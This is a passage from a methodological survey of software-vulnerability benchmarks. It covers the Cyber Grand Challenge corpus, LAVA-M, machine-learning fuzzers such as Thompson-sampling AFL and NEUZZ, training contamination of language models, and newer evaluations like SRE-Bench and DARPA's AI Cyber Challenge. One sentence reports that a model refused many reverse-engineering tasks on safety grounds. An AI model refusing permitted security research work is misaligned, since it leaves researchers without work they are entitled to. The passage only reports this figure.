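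They didn't modify any challenges from the corpus, which they considered close to reality on most measures. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against LAVA-M than against the corpus. It suggests that AFL would find fewer flaws in the corpus if the programs transformed their input as often as real ones do, but one modified utility isn't enough to estimate the size of that effect.

### Rankings on the corpus and on real programs

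An unrealistic benchmark can still rank tools correctly. Zhao and colleagues ran the same fuzzers on the corpus and on 18 real programs from another benchmark, UniFuzz, which allows a direct check. AFLFast, FairFuzz and EcoFuzz are variants of AFL that choose inputs in different ways.

| Fuzzer | Flaws found in the corpus | Bugs found in UniFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFuzz | 87 | 53 |
| AFLFast | 83 | 41 |
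| AFL | 83 | 35 |
| FairFuzz | 76 | 30 |
| EcoFuzz | 73 | 25 |

The fuzzers rank in the same order, except that AFL and AFLFast tie on the corpus but not on UniFuzz. Zhao and colleagues also tested three fuzzers based on AFL++, AFL's successor, and those three kept their order too.

AlphaFuzz found 5% more flaws than AFL in the corpus but 51% more bugs in UniFuzz, so the size of its lead did not carry over. One program, pdftotext, accounts for seven of the 18 extra bugs in UniFuzz. The 51% is also uncertain because the UniFuzz totals depend on automatic removal of duplicates, which Klees and colleagues found unreliable.

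This agreement is encouraging for using the corpus to rank fuzzers, but all eight are closely related and differ mainly in how they choose inputs, so it may not hold for tools that work very differently. Geng and colleagues describe another team's test in which it broke down on LAVA-M. Angora, a fuzzer designed to solve comparisons, found almost all of the injected flaws and easily beat AFL, but AFL did better on some real vulnerabilities.

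### Benchmarks built from real programs

Benchmarks built from real programs also have weaknesses. Google's Fuzzer Test Suite had 25 real programs with known bugs, but Klees and colleagues noted that its starting inputs mostly let a fuzzer find the target bug within minutes. Google later launched FuzzBench, a free service that runs fuzzers on open-source programs. At first, it measured how much code each fuzzer reached. Klees and colleagues accept this only as a secondary measure because the link between code coverage and bugs found may be weak.

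Magma has real bugs and built-in detectors, so it comes closer than the CGC programs to combining realistic code with countable flaws. That removes much of the reason to use the CGC programs for comparing fuzzers with one another. They are still an option for comparing fuzzers with static analysers, as Hassler and colleagues did.

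## Tests of machine-learning tools, 2018 to 2026

Machine-learning tools need to be tested on different programs from the ones they trained on. The Cyber Grand Challenge corpus is large enough to split for this purpose, while LAVA-M, with only four utilities, is too small. The challenge programs also share little code, so a tool can be trained on half of them and tested on mostly unfamiliar code in the other half. Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg (2018) at Bloomberg split the programs this way in *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* to train and test a method for improving how the fuzzer AFL changes its inputs.

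### Learning which changes pay off

AFL makes a new input by altering an old one. It has 16 kinds of change, such as flipping a bit, adding a number, deleting bytes, copying part of the input or inserting a text string found in the program. It picks among them uniformly at random, regardless of the program.

No single mix of mutations suits every program, as two of the challenges show. ASCII_Content_Server, a simple web server, requires each command to begin with a keyword such as QUERY. Flipping bits tends to corrupt the keyword, so inserting whole keywords or copying earlier commands should work better. ASL6parse decodes a format without keywords, so random bytes and small changes to the length fields are more promising.

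Karamcheti and colleagues first looked for a better fixed mix of input changes. They ran FidgetyAFL, which is AFL set to skip its opening stage of systematic changes, on 75 training programs for 24 hours. They counted how often each kind of change contributed to an input that took a new path, and used each kind's share of the total as its new probability.

Their main version learns a separate mix for each program while fuzzing it. It uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options whose success rates are unknown. For each kind of change k, the fuzzer keeps a probability distribution over θ_k, the chance that the change contributes to an input that takes a new path. The distribution starts as Beta(1, 1000), which has an average of about 0.1%. After s successes and f failures it becomes

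θ_k ~ Beta(1 + s, 1000 + f),

with an average of (1 + s)/(1001 + s + f). Every ten minutes, the fuzzer draws a random value from each distribution and sets the probability of choosing change k to

p_k = θ_k / (θ_1 + … + θ_16).

For example, two kinds of change might each be tried 10,000 times, with 29 successes for the first and 9 for the second. Their averages would be 30/11,001 and 10/11,001, or about 0.27% and 0.09%. If these were the only two kinds, the fuzzer would choose the first about 75% of the time. The starting distribution limits the effect of early luck, so one success in ten tries raises the average to only about 0.2%, rather than the raw success rate of 10%. Because the fuzzer uses random draws instead of the averages, a kind of change with little data can still get a high value and be tried again.

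AFL may apply up to 128 changes to an input before running it, which makes it hard to tell which changes helped. Karamcheti and colleagues therefore fixed the number at four, which worked best in two-hour trials on the training programs.

#### Results on 75 test programs

The researchers counted 200 programs in the corpus and used the 150 that read standard input, all in the cb-multios version for Linux. They used half for training and half for testing. Their measure, relative coverage, is the number of paths a fuzzer found in a program divided by the highest number found by any fuzzer in the comparison. The table gives the average over the 75 test programs after 24 hours.

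| Fuzzer | Relative coverage | Crashing paths |
|---|---|---|
| AFL, standard settings | 0.63 | 554 |
| FidgetyAFL | 0.84 | 780 |
| Fixed mix from the training programs | 0.87 | 766 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.93 | 1,336 |

Thompson sampling found more paths than FidgetyAFL on 52 of the 75 programs. FidgetyAFL is AFL with one option changed, and that option raised coverage by 0.21, more than twice what Thompson sampling then added. A study that compared a new tool only with standard AFL could therefore report a large gain even if the tool was worse than FidgetyAFL.

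Some of the gain may also come from the limit of four changes per input. On the training programs, that limit alone raised FidgetyAFL from 0.82 to 0.85. The final test did not include FidgetyAFL with only this limit added, so it can't separate the two effects.

Hundreds of paths can lead to the same flaw, so the 1,336 crashing paths do not represent 1,336 separate flaws. Thompson sampling here favours changes that produce new paths, so it could find many paths to flaws that FidgetyAFL also found. Running the crashing inputs on the patched versions would have helped to show whether it did, but the paper reports no such check. The fixed mix is another reason for caution, because it reached slightly more code than FidgetyAFL but had slightly fewer crashes.

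Karamcheti and colleagues also compared their Thompson sampling fuzzer with FairFuzz, the AFL variant that concentrates on rarely taken branches. Thompson sampling again did better, finding 1,287 crashing paths to FairFuzz's 734. They expected the two methods to complement each other, since FairFuzz chooses which inputs to change and Thompson sampling chooses how to change them, but the combination found only 245. This is possibly because Thompson sampling learned its mix of changes from all inputs, while FairFuzz applied that mix to a small and unusual group of them.

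The results on LAVA-M were inconclusive. Over three runs, Thompson sampling found an average of 31 bugs in the program base64 and FidgetyAFL found 26, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the program who, Thompson sampling found 106 and FidgetyAFL found 201. Karamcheti and colleagues blamed the small number of programs and the injected flaws, which a random fuzzer triggers largely by luck. They also suspected that their limit of four changes contributed, because it keeps every new input close to its parent.

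### Predicting what an input will do

Later in 2018, the same group tried to reduce the number of useless inputs that AFL runs. Most inputs follow a path that AFL has already covered, but AFL can detect this only by running them. In *Improving Grey-Box Fuzzing by Modeling Program Behavior*, Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg (2018) trained a model to predict the path in advance, so that the fuzzer could run only the inputs whose path was hard to predict.

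The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. It counts how often each pair of adjacent bytes occurs in an input, and from these counts it estimates a probability for each path seen so far. The fuzzer then measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

If the model gives two known paths a probability of 50% each, the entropy H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it gives them 99% and 1%, H is 0.06. AFL generates a batch of inputs, and the fuzzer runs the fraction with the highest entropy and discards the rest. The model then retrains on the results.

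The test used 24 randomly chosen programs from the port. Each run began with three minutes of FidgetyAFL, followed by 50,000 executions with one of four strategies.

| Strategy | Relative coverage |
|---|---|
| FidgetyAFL in batches | 0.680 |
| FidgetyAFL | 0.706 |
| Random choice from each batch | 0.755 |
| Choice by the model | 0.816 |

The model's lead grew with more examples. But choosing at random from the same batches, which involves no learning, accounts for nearly half of the improvement over FidgetyAFL.

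The weak point of this experiment is its budget of 50,000 executions. AFL can run hundreds of inputs a second, so that many may take only a few minutes, and the comparison leaves out the time spent training the model and ranking the inputs. The results show that the method saves executions but don't establish that it saves time, which is what someone fuzzing a small, fast program would care about. The paper's abstract mentions more crashes, but its results cover only paths.

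### NEUZZ

*NEUZZ* (2018) presented a fuzzer that uses a neural network to decide which bytes of an input to change. Small changes to an input usually have no effect on the path the program takes, until one sends it down another branch, so the fuzzer has no slope to follow towards the new branch. A neural network trained on past inputs approximates this behaviour with a smooth function, whose slope the fuzzer can use to choose which bytes to change.

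NEUZZ first runs AFL for an hour to collect inputs, about 2,000 per program in its main tests on real software. It trains a neural network on these inputs to predict which jumps between blocks of code each input will cause. To reach a chosen jump, NEUZZ calculates the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's prediction responds to each input byte. It selects the bytes with the largest gradients and moves them up and down through their possible values, from 0 to 255. Inputs that cause new jumps are added to the training data.

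The developers chose 50 programs at random from the corpus and ran each fuzzer on each program for six hours. Their graphics processors limited how many programs they could test.

| Fuzzer | Programs with a bug found, of 50 |
|---|---|
| AFL | 21 |
| Driller | 25 |
| NEUZZ | 31 |

NEUZZ found bugs in every program where AFL or Driller did, and in six others. One was CROMU_00027, which appears to be the ASCII_Content_Server of the Thompson-sampling study. Reaching its flaw requires the keyword VISUALIZE, which AFL didn't generate in six hours.

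But NEUZZ differed from AFL in more than its neural network. It also used a modified compiler that exposes comparisons with fixed values, so that it could solve a keyword one byte at a time. A four-byte comparison then takes at most 1,024 tries instead of billions. Karamcheti and colleagues had instead helped with keywords by giving every fuzzer the text strings found in the program. AFL-laf-intel, a version of AFL that also splits comparisons, was tested on LAVA-M and on real programs but not on the corpus, so it is unclear how much of the ten-program difference between NEUZZ and AFL is due to the neural network.

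#### The dispute over NEUZZ

Later re-evaluations used real software. *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program Smoothing Based Fuzzing* tested NEUZZ and a related fuzzer on 28 open-source projects in 2022 and found that the fuzzers' coverage could be unstable. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) found that AFL beat NEUZZ on 20 of 23 targets. They built an improved version, Neuzz++, but conventional fuzzers almost always beat it too.

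NEUZZ's developers rejected this result in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), blaming bugs in the re-evaluation, including errors in collecting the training data and fuzzing results. In their preliminary corrected runs, NEUZZ beat AFL on four programs from FuzzBench. Four programs are too few to re-establish the original claim, but if the bugs were as serious as the developers say, the 20 of 23 result isn't reliable either.

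None of these studies repeated the experiment on the corpus, so no one has independently checked the totals of 31 and 21 programs. Both totals come from a single test that did not use the stronger AFL settings Karamcheti and colleagues had found so effective.

### Language models and published answers

Large language models became the main machine-learning tools in security research around 2023, but few if any prominent studies seem to have used the corpus to test how well they find, exploit or repair flaws. A language model may have been trained on a program in the corpus, along with its flaw and its fix, whereas a learning fuzzer such as NEUZZ starts with little or no information about each program.

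The corpus is at high risk of training contamination because its source code, PoVs and authors' descriptions of the flaws have been public for about a decade, in several copies. A model that names the right flaw may have analysed the code or may remember the description, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The source code can also reveal the vulnerability to a model that has never seen the code, because the same files contain the vulnerable code, the patch and the switch that selects between them. Anyone who tests a language model on the source has to remove the patched code and the switches first, and withhold the descriptions and PoVs.

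In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) raised both problems with other public benchmarks. File names in Juliet, for example, include the type of flaw. They also cite an analysis of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples than on others. That figure is the largest gap in the analysis and comes from a different kind of test, so it can't be used to decide how far to discount a score on the corpus.

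Published solutions did not raise language models' scores on AICrypto, a benchmark of cryptography tasks. A high score on the Cyber Grand Challenge corpus would be hard to interpret, but it would not by itself be evidence of memorisation.

### Private programs and recent contests

One remedy is to write new programs and never publish them. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues did this for SRE-Bench, described in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026). SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its binary alone. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on 19 private programs, which the team compiled into 262 versions with different settings and protections. Other researchers can't download the programs, so they submit a model and the team runs the test.

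OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions that produced a gradable result, while the newer GPT-6-Astra solved 82.3%. GPT-6-Astra's figure excludes 81 of the 262 versions, mostly because the model refused the task on safety grounds. In a separate test without safeguards or budget limits, GPT-6-Astra solved 99.2% at least once in four attempts.

Spence and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more directly relevant to the corpus. They gave two models eight builds of each of three file compressors.

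| Program | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.5 | Average cost per build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 and $1.60 |
| Public gzip-type encoder with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 and $2.78 |
| Private, realistic size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $31.45 and $24.37 |

Spence and colleagues attribute the easy success on the second program to its public source code. Since they changed only about 200 lines, the result suggests that light edits to the corpus would not stop a model from recognizing it. The program in the first row was entirely new to the models, and they still solved every build for less than two dollars. The qualifier programs in the corpus are not much longer on average than that one. Finding a planted flaw is a different task from reverse engineering a compressor, but many of the challenges would probably be easy for current models even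 if nobody had published them.

An easier remedy is to use contest problems newer than the model's training data. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, in *Poster* (2026), collected 28 exploitation challenges from 11 public contests held after the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. With up to three one-hour attempts per challenge, Claude solved 11 (39%) and GPT solved 16 (57%). Models can still look up published solutions online, so the team discarded runs in which one did. The problems also go out of date, because the next generation of models may train on them.

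Both models found the vulnerability in nearly every challenge, Claude in 27 and GPT in 26. Far fewer runs got past address randomisation, a defence that DECREE lacks. A test on the original DECREE binaries would therefore skip the stage where these models failed most often, and could overstate how well they exploit ordinary systems.

### Real projects in place of the corpus

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was also a contest for fully automated systems, but it used real open-source C and Java projects instead of purpose-built binaries, and the organisers supplied access to language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025.

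The scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, spread over 24 code repositories ranging from about 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, using past vulnerabilities as inspiration, so that models would not have seen them in training. The models may still know the surrounding projects well.

A working patch earned up to six points, and a PoV earned up to two. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4. Shellphish, the team behind Driller, came fifth with 135.9. The scores are a poor measure of the systems' ability to find flaws because several systems broke down. The Trail of Bits system, for example, showed no activity after the third of the seven phases.

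Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried simpler tools on the same flaws under laboratory conditions. An ordinary parallel fuzzer, pointed at the right part of each project, found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54%. AFL alone had crashed the same share of the qualifier programs in the Driller study. The conditions differ too much for a close comparison, but a fuzzer can evidently still find at least half the flaws when large real programs replace small artificial ones. The programming language made more difference. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, which the corpus doesn't cover.

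Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was also given a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for each flaw and asked to repair it. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws. Two reviewers had to check the patches by hand, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. A wrong patch can also pass the polls in the corpus, so a study of language-model repairs would need a similar manual review.

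CyberGym, another benchmark for language models, contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities. The best scores in its 2025 paper were about 20%, but models have since improved so much that this figure is out of date. Using real vulnerabilities also creates a contamination problem once their fixes are public. The AI Cyber Challenge will have the same problem because its organisers are releasing the challenges as open source.
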